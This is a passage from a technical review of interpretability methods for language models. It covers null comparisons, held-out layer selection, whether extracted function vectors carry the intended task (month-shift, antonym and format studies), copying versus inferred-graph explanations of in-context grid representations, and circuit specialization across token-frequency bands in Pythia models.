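If the researcher searches several layers for the best score, every null run must include the same search. The test then compares the best real layer with the best layer of each null run, and 99 runs are still enough for a p-value of 0.01.

### Freezing choices before the test

Researchers can instead choose the layer on separate data. If none of a model's 32 layers has a real effect and each is tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81 per cent, if the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but trying several positions and thresholds raises it again.

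Eftekharizadeh used a fixed function of each question's identifier to divide 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for the final test. The methods could be revised on the development questions, and were revised when a single direction failed to represent up to seven options. Eftekharizadeh then fixed the layer, nulls and thresholds, and analysed a sample from the test group once for each model.

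In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection questions, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. A study that used only the selection questions would have reported an effect that did not replicate on the test questions.

The study chose the layer by how well the direction predicted the cue and ignored intervention effects, which kept the choice from favouring the hoped-for result. However, the best layers for prediction were layers 2 and 3, close to the input, where the cue is easiest to read, and the model may use it in other layers. A few-shot study could instead choose the layer by its intervention effect on development data, provided that the test data played no part in the choice.

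Two few-shot prompts with different queries may share demonstrations, so the researcher should divide the reviews first and then build each group's prompts only from its own reviews. Before running the test prompts, the researcher should record the layer, the token position, the selected heads, the strength of the intervention, the score and the threshold for success.

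## Checking which task an extracted vector carries

Even in a carefully prepared test, null comparisons can show only that random or scrambled vectors do not have the same effect as the extracted vector. That vector may still carry a different task from the one in the demonstrations. Researchers usually name a task vector after the prompts it came from, so a vector from prompts about opposites is called "the antonym vector" before anyone has read the answers it produces.

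The usual evidence for such a name consists of three results:

1. The model performs the task when the prompt contains demonstrations.
2. Repeated extractions from different prompts give nearly the same vector.
3. Inserting the vector into a zero-shot prompt raises accuracy on the task.

A model's good few-shot performance does not show that a vector extracted from it carries the task. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B for two tasks: finding the negating word in a sentence, and finding the part of the sentence that it negates. They tested the vectors only on sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations. The vectors reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy on the negating word, but only 0 to 50 per cent on the negated part, depending on the model and the output format.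 A simple heuristic found the negating word in 64.7 per cent of the original test sentences, about as often as the models did with demonstrations, so even the more accurate vectors may carry a similar shortcut.

Agreement between extractions does not show that a vector carries the intended task, because a vector for the wrong task can be just as consistent. Agreement and quality do often go together, though. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that with more demonstrations, vectors for the same task vary less and vectors for different tasks lie further apart, and it attributes better performance to these changes.

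Higher zero-shot accuracy is the strongest of the three results, but it is an average and may have a simple cause. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that earlier evidence alone does not distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation that depends on the input. For example, a vector that only made month names more likely could raise accuracy on a calendar task without helping the model calculate anything.

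### The month-shift experiment

In a 2026 experiment published as a forum post, researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B demonstrations that shifted a month by a fixed number of months. With a shift of 3, for example, March became June. They built a function vector for each shift from 0 to 11, using the outputs of influential attention heads.

The extraction was repeated with six sets of months. Each prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated the same few months.

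| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

All the vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the task from demonstrations, though barely on the hardest shift for the two largest sets. Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 for the full set and 0.99 for the smaller sets. Without a vector, the model repeated the queried month, which is correct only for a shift of 0. Its accuracy was therefore 1/12, or 0.08. Inserting the vectors raised accuracy to 0.26 even for September to December.

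The researchers then read the answers. Many of the vectors made the model name the month just before or just after the queried one, whatever the intended shift. To measure this, they compared the intended answer with its rival:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{n_{\text{intended}} - n_{\text{rival}}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers on items where the two tasks have different correct answers. The researchers left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the intended answer is the queried month itself or one of its neighbours. The margin is +1 if the model always performs the intended task and −1 if it always performs the rival task. For September to December, 95 per cent of the answers on the other nine shifts were neighbouring months, and the margin was −0.94.

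Accuracy could still triple because it was averaged over all 12 shifts. Vectors that are right for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 and wrong for the other nine have an accuracy of 3/12, or 0.25, close to the observed 0.26. The published figures fit this explanation closely. If the researchers tried each vector on all 12 months, they had 144 answers, including 108 for the nine shifts used to calculate the margin. If one of those 108 was the intended answer and 103 were neighbours, the margin would be −0.94. Adding 36 correct answers for the other three shifts would give an accuracy of 37/144, or 0.26.

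This calculation is a reconstruction, but it casts doubt on the researchers' claim that the vectors ignore the size of the shift. A vector that produced either neighbour at random would always be wrong for a shift of 0 and right half the time for shifts of 1 and 11. Its average accuracy would be 1/12, no better than using no vector. The vectors must therefore differ between shifts in some useful way. They may carry the direction of the shift but not its size, with a shift of 10 counting as two months back. This would also fit the almost even split of neighbours between the next month and the previous one. A table of answers for each shift would settle the question.

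### Why the narrow sets failed

The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. The model's few-shot accuracy did not drop on months that never appeared in the demonstrations, so it had learned the rule from them. The vectors were not just replaying the demonstrated pairs, because then they should have done best on queries from September to December, where the margin was exactly −1. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength that the researchers tried gave the vectors from the narrow sets a positive margin.

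They concluded that the number of distinct inputs was responsible. If a prompt contains $K$ demonstrations drawn with replacement from $N$ inputs, it has on average

$$N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^K\right]$$

distinct ones. With $K = 16$ and the queried month left out of the pool, this formula reproduces all four averages in the table. It is also useful for planning a study. Sixteen demonstrations from a pool of 400 reviews include 15.7 different ones on average, but tasks with few possible inputs, such as months, weekdays or digits, need a check.

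However, the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of distinct months from that of their position in the calendar. The four sets with negative margins were all unbroken runs of months, while the nine-month set was not. Demonstrations from a short run use months that are close together, which might by itself favour a neighbouring answer. A set such as January, March, May, July, September and November would keep the average at 4.9 distinct months without forming a run. If its margin were positive, the run would be the likelier cause of the negative margins. Another test could draw each prompt's three months from anywhere in the year, so that each prompt had little variety but the whole sample covered every month.

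Which months a set contains also seems to matter, since January to April and September to December had equally few distinct months but margins of −0.70 and −0.94. The relationship with few-shot accuracy is also less simple than the researchers suggest, because accuracy on the hardest shift rose as the sets shrank to six months, then fell at four.

How few-shot prompts form a function vector may be part of the explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration by letting the final token attend only to that demonstration and the query. In Gemma-2 2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector of the whole prompt:

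$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

with an average cosine of at least 0.925. If the same holds in Llama, a prompt with only three distinct months adds up a few similar vectors many times over. Anything peculiar to those months would then have little chance to average out.

The month researchers suggest that three distinct inputs leave the task underdetermined, so the vector carries a familiar alternative instead. This explanation is only partly convincing. Wang and colleagues used demonstrations that fitted two rules, and found that the relevant heads attended more to demonstrations that fitted only one. In the month study, however, a demonstration that turns September into February does not fit the neighbour rule. It leaves open other rules, such as a list of three memorized pairs, but that does not explain why the model should answer with a neighbour.

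### Agreement and thresholds in the month study

The high agreement between the two halves is limited evidence that a vector is specific to its task, because vectors for different tasks may agree almost as closely. According to the researchers, a component common to all 12 vectors made up 80 to 95 per cent of them. If this is a share of their squared length and the remaining parts are unrelated, vectors for two different shifts will have a cosine of 0.80 to 0.95, not far below the 0.99 agreement for a single shift. Subtracting the average over all shifts before comparing the halves would make the test stricter.

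Vectors from smaller sets also agree more easily, because prompts built from the same three months are very similar. That probably explains why the vectors with the worst margins agreed slightly better than those from the full set.

The choice of null comparison also affected the study's thresholds. For each test, the researchers generated random data of the right shape 300 times and used the highest score as the threshold. They calculated a second threshold by shuffling the real vectors among the 12 shifts. The median ratio of the random-data threshold to the shuffled one was 0.79, so the two were usually similar. But compared with the shuffled threshold, the random-data threshold was about 150 times too low on two tests and 100 times too high on another.

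Shuffling keeps the real vectors, including their large common component, and breaks only their link with the shifts. Random data has no such component unless the researcher builds it in, which may explain some of the extreme differences. The shuffled threshold is therefore better for testing whether the vectors vary with the shift. It still does not show which task the vectors carry, because vectors that carry only the direction of the shift also vary with the shift.

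The study is a forum post about one model, one family of tasks and one extraction method. An alternative method, which takes the whole hidden state instead of the outputs of selected heads, gave negative margins even with all 12 months, so it provided no working vector for comparison. The researchers also devised the margin only after seeing the answers. We therefore cannot tell how common the problem is, but one clear case is enough to show that the three usual results do not guarantee that a vector carries the intended task.

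### Vectors that also carry the format

Even when the inputs vary widely, a vector can carry the language or layout of its prompts along with the right relation. Opiełka and colleagues tested this on seven relations, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals. For each relation, they wrote 50 open-ended prompts in English, 50 open-ended prompts in another language and 50 multiple-choice questions in English, for a total of 1,050 prompts. They ran these on four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

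Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when they came from different formats. But in Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across relations. Someone who compared only vectors from English open-ended prompts would have found high similarity without learning whether it came from the relation or the format.

The researchers then inserted antonym vectors into a prompt that mixed demonstrations of English antonyms with demonstrations of French translation. The query was "salty". Without a vector, the model gave 49 per cent probability to the start of the French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet".

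| Source of the antonym vector | Tokens whose probability rose most |
|---|---|
| English open-ended prompts | "sweet" (+56 points) |
| French open-ended prompts | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the beginnings of French words for "sweet" |
| English multiple-choice prompts | An opening bracket (+53) |

The French vector clearly carried the idea of an opposite, but it also carried the language. Vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers almost as much, so the language part may be a general signal to answer in a foreign language.

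The correct answer in the multiple-choice prompts is a letter, so a vector that faithfully represents the task should not promote "sweet". These prompts also had three demonstrations instead of five. The result is good evidence that the vector depends on the form of the answer, but weaker evidence that it lacks the relation.

Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from heads whose outputs for a given relation were similar in every format. These "concept vectors" raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively, so they were much less sensitive to the source prompts. But they had little effect in zero-shot prompts, where the relation was not already present. A vector can therefore represent a relation consistently across formats but be unable to start the task by itself.

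Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reached a more favourable conclusion about function vectors. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with eight templates per task, inserting vectors from each template into prompts that used each of the others, for a total of 4,032 combinations. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors reached an accuracy of 0.738 with the same template and 0.744 with others, although English-to-Spanish vectors fell from 0.833 to 0.656.

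The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Nadaf changed the wording but kept the language of the prompt and the kind of answer. He also subtracted the average zero-shot state for the same template, which may have removed much of the format's contribution, whereas Opiełka and colleagues simply added up the outputs of the selected heads.

Transfer may also have looked so good because every template contained a word that named the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is". A vector that only made the model more likely to give a short, direct answer could therefore have raised accuracy on any of the templates. Consistent with this, tasks with higher accuracy before the intervention also tended to have higher accuracy after it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the models. Inserting the vector into a neutral prompt that contains only the input and a separator would be a stricter test.

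Nadaf found in the same study that, after accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer. Even when similarity is high, checking which task a vector carries therefore requires inserting it and reading the model's answers.

### Demonstrations and instructions

Researchers can also specify a task without demonstrations, with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". If a vector represented the task itself, the model should form similar vectors and rely on similar heads for both kinds of prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* tested this on about 50 tasks. It used a larger Llama model to write the instructions and selected the five that worked best for each task.

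To find the relevant heads, the researchers needed an uninformative control prompt, but there is no obvious way to shuffle an instruction. They tried three replacements of similar probability under the model: token sequences sampled from the model, natural text of about the same length, and instructions for other tasks. Only the last still indicates that there is a task to perform. The selected heads differed little between the three, so the researchers averaged the results.

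Vectors from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 in the best models, but they mostly used different heads than the vectors from demonstrations did. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, the two kinds shared seven in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is small, but two random selections of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average.

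In most models, inserting both vectors together gave higher accuracy than inserting either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. The researchers checked this by inserting the same vector twice. In some cases this worked about as well as inserting both, so part of the benefit came from the intervention being stronger. The difference in heads is better evidence that the two prompts work differently.

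These results do not rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model, as the study acknowledges, but they limit what we can conclude from one kind of prompt. A vector extracted from demonstrations of countries and capitals is evidence about how the model learns that task from demonstrations, and an instruction may produce a different representation.

### The position of the source token

Even within one prompt, the result depends on which token supplies the vector. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) copied hidden states from few-shot prompts to the corresponding tokens of zero-shot prompts. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 14 simple tasks, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3.

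States from the colon just before the answer transferred most tasks successfully, and more demonstrations made them more effective. States from the other format tokens, such as "Q", "A" and the line break, had almost no effect on most tasks. Yet a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from all of these states. Its accuracy stayed high for a group of tasks with shared vocabulary, so differences in wording do not fully explain the result. A successful probe at an earlier token therefore does not show that the state there will work as a task vector.

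Two counting tasks were exceptions. The models learned them from demonstrations, but the transferred state recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, even with 32 demonstrations. The task information may be spread over several tokens or layers.

The researchers also combined different tasks in one answer, such as an antonym followed by another operation on a second word. The vector from the colon carried only the first part. Information about later parts appeared at the commas between the answers, although copying the states at the commas alone did not fully restore those parts. If a task has two parts and a vector produces only the first, average accuracy can reach 50 per cent, which looks like partial success on the whole task. Li and colleagues avoided this misreading by reporting each part separately.

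In a small preprint, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found no transfer when they replaced one token's hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although probes at that token identified the task perfectly. They concluded that the model spreads the task over many tokens. However, they replaced the state at the last demonstration token or the first query token, not at the colon just before the answer, so their result does not contradict the successful transfers by Li and colleagues.

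The researchers had more success when they replaced the states of all the demonstrated answers at once. One pair of tasks reached 94 per cent transfer, but the average over all 56 pairs was 16.7 per cent. They argue that the model stores a template for the output, partly because nothing transferred between a task that capitalizes a word and one that also adds a full stop.

That comparison is weak evidence because both tasks capitalize the word. The only visible change an intervention could make was to add or remove the full stop, so the lack of transfer isn't evidence that the operation failed to carry over. If anything, it counts against the claim that the source prompt's template replaces the target's.

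### Naming a rival and scoring the answers

Cheng and Zhang's scoring method is still worth copying. They classed each answer as correct for the source task, correct for the target task, or neither. A study of a task vector can do the same with the intended task and the task the vector is most likely to carry instead. The best candidates for that second task are usually simpler or more common tasks that give the same answer as the intended one on many inputs.

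| Intended task | Possible rival | Queries that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Shift a month by three | Name a neighbouring month | All months |
| Give the past tense | Copy the verb | "walk", but not "put" |
| Name a country's capital | Name its largest city | Canada, but not France |
| Give an English antonym | Give a French antonym | Words whose antonyms differ in spelling |
| Classify a film review | Always answer "positive" | Negative reviews |

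Another possibility for the sentiment prompt is that the vector only makes the words "positive" and "negative" more likely, and the model classifies the review using what it learned in pre-training. True labels cannot rule this out, because such a vector would also raise zero-shot accuracy and would lead to the intended answer on every review the model can already classify. A researcher can test for it by extracting the vector from prompts with flipped labels. The intended answer to a favourable review is then "negative", but a vector that only promotes the label words would still lead to "positive". This test works only if the model follows the flipped labels when the demonstrations are in the prompt.

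The researcher should report the intended, rival and other answers separately as well as the margin. A margin of +0.35, as in the full month set, could mean 35 per cent intended answers and no rivals, or 65 per cent intended answers and 30 per cent rivals. If the shares are $p$ and $q$ and the $n$ queries are independent, the margin has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p + q - (p-q)^2}{n}}.$$

If 60 of 100 queries produce the intended answer and 30 produce a rival answer, the margin is 0.30 and its standard error is 0.09. This standard error reflects only the choice of queries, so the researcher should also extract the vector from several groups of demonstration sets and compare the margins.

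A study should report its results item by item, or at least for each shift, label or part of the answer, because an average can hide the pattern that identifies the rival task. It should also state how many distinct inputs each prompt contains, and repeat the test with vectors from prompts in other formats and, where possible, another language. If the vector from a French prompt produces French antonyms, "antonym in the language of the prompt" is a more accurate name for the task than "antonym".

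The most damaging rival may not be obvious beforehand, so it is sensible to look for rivals in the answers to development queries and then calculate the margin on new queries.

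## Testing a simpler explanation of an internal pattern

A vector can pass the usual checks and still carry the wrong task. Similarly, a pattern in the hidden states can be perfectly reliable and still have a simpler cause than the one a researcher proposes. More samples and null comparisons usually won't reveal that cause, so the researcher needs a different procedure:

1. Name the simplest mechanism that would also produce the pattern.
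2. Find a measurement for which the two explanations predict different results.
3. Take that measurement.
4. Check that the test would detect a real difference.

Suppose the hidden states at the label "positive" become more like those at words of praise as the researcher adds demonstrations. The model may be learning what the label means and using this to answer. But some attention heads copy information from each review to its label anyway, and the resemblance could be a by-product of this copying. The researcher can test this by erasing the resemblance and checking whether the model's answers change. If it is only a by-product, they should stay the same.

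### The grid in the hidden states

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They generated a random walk between neighbouring words and gave the resulting sequence to Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy score was the total probability the model assigned to neighbours of the current word.

The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens. They then drew the averages in two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. After a long walk, the drawing resembled the grid. They also computed the Dirichlet energy,

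$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and the researchers concluded that the model reorganizes its representations and that this enables it to do the task.

They did consider a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours from earlier in the prompt. With $n$ words, the probability that a given word has appeared among $l$ tokens is about

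$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

For a grid of 25 words, this curve reaches 98 per cent after 100 tokens. The model's accuracy did not follow it, or a similar curve that required two earlier appearances, so the explanation was rejected. However, both curves assume perfect copying, and a real copying mechanism may need many repetitions to become reliable. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reuses the task and treats the point where copying becomes possible only as a reference, not as an upper limit on learning.

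### Removing attention heads

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, re-examined the result in the same model. An induction circuit combines induction heads with previous-token heads, which copy information about each word to the position after it. Every word that followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so copying one of them always gives a correct next word and requires no knowledge of the grid.

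Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. The accuracies are averages over 16 walks.

| Heads removed | Accuracy after a long walk | Grid in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| Random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
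| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Lost |

Guessing among the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.20. The random heads came from anywhere in the model outside the two top-32 lists, so they did not match the selected heads by layer, but the difference between 0.85 and 0.30 or 0.40 is probably too large for that mismatch to explain. Accuracy stopped improving with longer walks when the previous-token heads were missing, but kept rising without the induction heads.

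The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that the grid is not enough for good performance. But it does not show that the grid is a by-product. If the induction heads read the grid, removing these heads would also lower accuracy and leave the grid in place. Removing the previous-token heads destroys both the grid and the information needed for copying, so both explanations predict the low accuracy.

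### How averaging produces a grid

Arditi's explanation of the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's state therefore contains something of all its neighbours. To test whether this is enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

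$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Before this step, PCA showed a shapeless cloud. Afterwards it showed a clear 4-by-4 grid.

The reason is easiest to see on a large ring, where every word has two neighbours. Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so if they have length 1, the squared distance between any two is about 2. After the averaging step, it is about 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for all others. Mixing alone therefore lowers the energy relative to the overall spread. Park and colleagues proved that if the hidden states minimize the energy without collapsing to a single point, a PCA plot of them will show the graph. The plot and the energy are therefore closely related measurements, and neither is enough to determine what brought the neighbours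 together. A probe for which words are neighbours, like the one Matsutani and colleagues trained on a grid of fruit names, could also detect this mixing.

If this explanation is right, a single hidden state should also reflect the word before it. Arditi plotted the last 200 states of a walk. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its state tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

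Arditi acknowledges that the toy model leaves out a lot. Real heads transform a vector before adding it, and many later layers then process the result. The results also come from a single task in which copying is enough to do well.

The most serious gap is that the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, although previous-token heads are active from the start. More averaging cannot explain this in the original study, because Park and colleagues always averaged over at most 50 tokens, so the hidden states themselves must change as the walk gets longer. Other heads may attend to earlier occurrences of the same word and so collect information about more of its neighbours. Arditi points to a theory in which mixing accumulates across layers and context, but has not tested it on this model.

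### Removing the grid and keeping the heads

In a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) ran the test that the head removals left undone. Ransome used ten walks with the same words in the same places, found three directions that captured most of the grid, and erased them from the hidden states. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent. Erasing three random directions instead left it at 89.7 per cent.

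Ransome concludes that the grid contributes to performance, although the model can partly do the task without it. The result is evidence that the grid is not just a by-product, but erasing random directions is a weak control because it barely changes a state. The grid directions contain much more of what distinguishes the 16 words, so erasing them may make it harder for an induction head to identify the current word. Accuracy would then fall even if no part of the model used the arrangement of the words.

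A better control would be to erase directions fitted to the same 16 words in a different arrangement, with edits of the same size. Ransome found that rearranging the words gives directions that barely align with the original ones, so this comparison is feasible. If erasing the new directions also lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points, the original arrangement would not be the cause of the drop.

Ransome also combined the two kinds of removal. Removing 32 "copy heads" lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and erasing the grid as well lowered it to 20. Ransome interprets the additional losses from combined removals as evidence that the heads and the grid contribute separately. But accuracy was already close to guessing with 32 heads removed, so the further eight-point drop is weak evidence of how much the grid contributes in the intact model.

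### Tests that copying should fail

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers the graph. They mixed segments from a grid walk and a ring walk over the same 16 words, and PCA showed the two graphs in separate directions, whereas they expect copying to produce one blended pattern. Applying Arditi's averaging formula to the same mixed walks would test that expectation directly.

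The paper's energy measurement does not support its claim that the ring became clearer as the context grew. A clearer ring should have lowered the normalized energy, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828. The rise is also smaller than the reported spread of 0.076.

The researchers also copied the final hidden state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended on the same word. In late layers, this transferred the preference for grid neighbours, even for pairs of words that were never adjacent in the ring prompt. They take this as evidence against simple copying of observed transitions. However, those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt that supplied the state, and an induction head could have written the neighbour into the state before the researchers copied it.

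The steering result is harder to explain by copying. Adding a single direction, the average difference between grid and ring states, recovered 0.449 of the gap between the two prompts' preferences, while random and shuffled-label directions had almost no effect. If the model were copying from a list of observed successors, that list would differ for every word, so one direction should not work for all of them. But the direction may partly carry word frequency, because a grid walk visits central words twice as often as corner words, while a ring walk visits all words equally. Favouring central words would tend to favour grid neighbours. Shuffling the graph labels also removes this frequency difference, so the shuffled-label control cannot rule out this explanation.

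A cleaner test would leave a step out of the walk, for instance by going from "apple" to "bird" but never from "bird" to "apple". Copying what followed "bird" would never give "apple", whereas a model that had inferred an undirected grid should assign it some probability. The researcher should test this when the walk has reached "bird" from a word other than "apple", because repeating the previous word is always a valid answer in the original task. The walk should also be short, since the step's absence from a long walk would be good evidence that it is not allowed.

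Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use the grid for anything else. They gave three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The hidden states reflected the graph about equally well in both cases. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk was in their reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message.

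The researchers describe such representations as largely inert, meaning a probe could read them but the model does not use them. The copying explanation predicts the same result, because when the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens separate it from the answer. The current token is no longer a word from the grid, so an induction head has nothing to look up. Nobody has confirmed this by removing heads in these models.

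In a second task, each walk came before examples of a rule such as "name the word two steps down". The walk never moves two steps at once, so copying from it does not help. Accuracy was low for most combinations of graph and rule, and reached about 40 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid. Even that accuracy does not require knowledge of the grid, because the six examples use 12 of the 16 words. This leaves only three words besides the query, two of which are possible answers to the rule. Guessing among those three would be right a third of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule itself was not too difficult for them.

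Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on words arranged in a line but poorly on grids. Newer models may do better. The results on open models are more relevant to the original dispute, and they fit the view that the model is copying better than the view that it can use the grid freely. Ransome's experiment still leaves open whether the grid helps with the walk itself.

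### Circuits that differ in structure

Makou and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for a different pattern. In their copying task, a model must repeat the token that followed an earlier sequence. They varied how common the tokens were in the Pythia models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. They matched the bands for word length and drew three fresh samples per condition, which gave 75 circuits from the five models.

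Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. This could reflect specialization, but it could also reflect arbitrary selection. Circuits vary a lot when researchers redraw the prompts, and if a model has several routes to the same answer, small differences between prompts can determine which route the search keeps. Since both explanations predict structural differences, one way to distinguish them is to test whether each circuit works clearly better on its own band, which only specialization predicts.

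| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In a cross-condition transfer test on Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands share little more than half their connections, but lose only about two points of accuracy when tested on another band.

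The averages hide an asymmetry. In the same model, circuits from rarer tokens scored 92.1 per cent on common ones, while circuits from common tokens scored only 71.7 per cent on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-token circuits being larger. Averaging over all combinations removes such differences, because a generally better circuit raises the scores on its own band and on other bands equally, and easier inputs raise every circuit's scores equally.

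They also report that connections found in only one band help other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. These figures probably include the effect of other connections, because in all five models the reported gain on a circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the shared core and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every connection outside the core, including many that occur in several bands and would naturally transfer. The accuracies of whole circuits are better evidence.

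The core depends on how strictly one defines it. Connections present in all five conditions recovered 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding connections present in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in the four larger models. Keeping only the connections present in every condition can therefore miss most of a shared mechanism when the search selects among alternative routes.

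The researchers also swapped hidden states between bands and found that the output nearly always matched the swapped-in state. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the finished answer.

Circuits for subject-verb agreement also transferred well, although in Pythia-410m they had a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own band. Similar circuits don't imply identical processing, since in the copying task the model's prediction settled in later layers for rare tokens than for common ones.

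### Positive controls and detectable effects

Good transfer is informative only if the test would have detected specialized circuits. Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. The model had to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and answer from a table it had memorized in training after the other.

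Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs damaged only the memorized answers. The researchers then ran their circuit search on those six. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule. Circuits had an accuracy of 0.999 on their own rule and 0.577 on the other, which is close to guessing because the score compared only two possible answers.

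The method can therefore detect a complete separation between attention heads and MLPs in a tiny model, but it might miss a partial difference in a larger one. A series of controls in which the two mechanisms share more and more components would show where detection fails.

A power calculation addresses part of this problem. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the smallest effect that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

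$$\delta_{\min} \approx 2.8 \times \text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. In the copying study, the smallest detectable advantage was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The observed advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in every model, so the study did find a small effect.

Makou and colleagues suspect that this effect comes from how they disable connections, which is by replacing their activations with those from a corrupted prompt. When they set the activations to zero instead, the advantage disappeared, but the three larger models also fell to near-chance accuracy, where little difference could remain. When they replaced the activations with their average, the advantage was not significant either, but its estimated size in those three models rose to about 5 to 7 points, so this result is not evidence that the effect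 disappeared. The safest conclusion is that any specialization is small compared with the circuits' overall accuracy.

The evaluation method can also hide differences between circuits. A strict evaluation keeps only the selected connections, while a common, looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. In Pythia-1.4b, the looser evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy from about 0.12 to 0.97. Two circuits could transfer perfectly under it because it had restored the connections that each lacked.

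### Circuits from different demonstration sets

Makou and colleagues extracted all their circuits from prompts without demonstrations, so any lesson for few-shot prompts is an inference. Their few-shot prompts reduced the difference in accuracy between frequency bands in the three largest models, but they did not search for circuits using those prompts. Demonstration sets seem likely to cause at least as much arbitrary variation as token frequency, since they change many more properties of the prompt.

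If a circuit extracted from prompts with film reviews shares few connections with one extracted from prompts with restaurant reviews, that is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A researcher should extract several circuits for each kind of review from fresh demonstration sets and test them all on both kinds of prompt. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.

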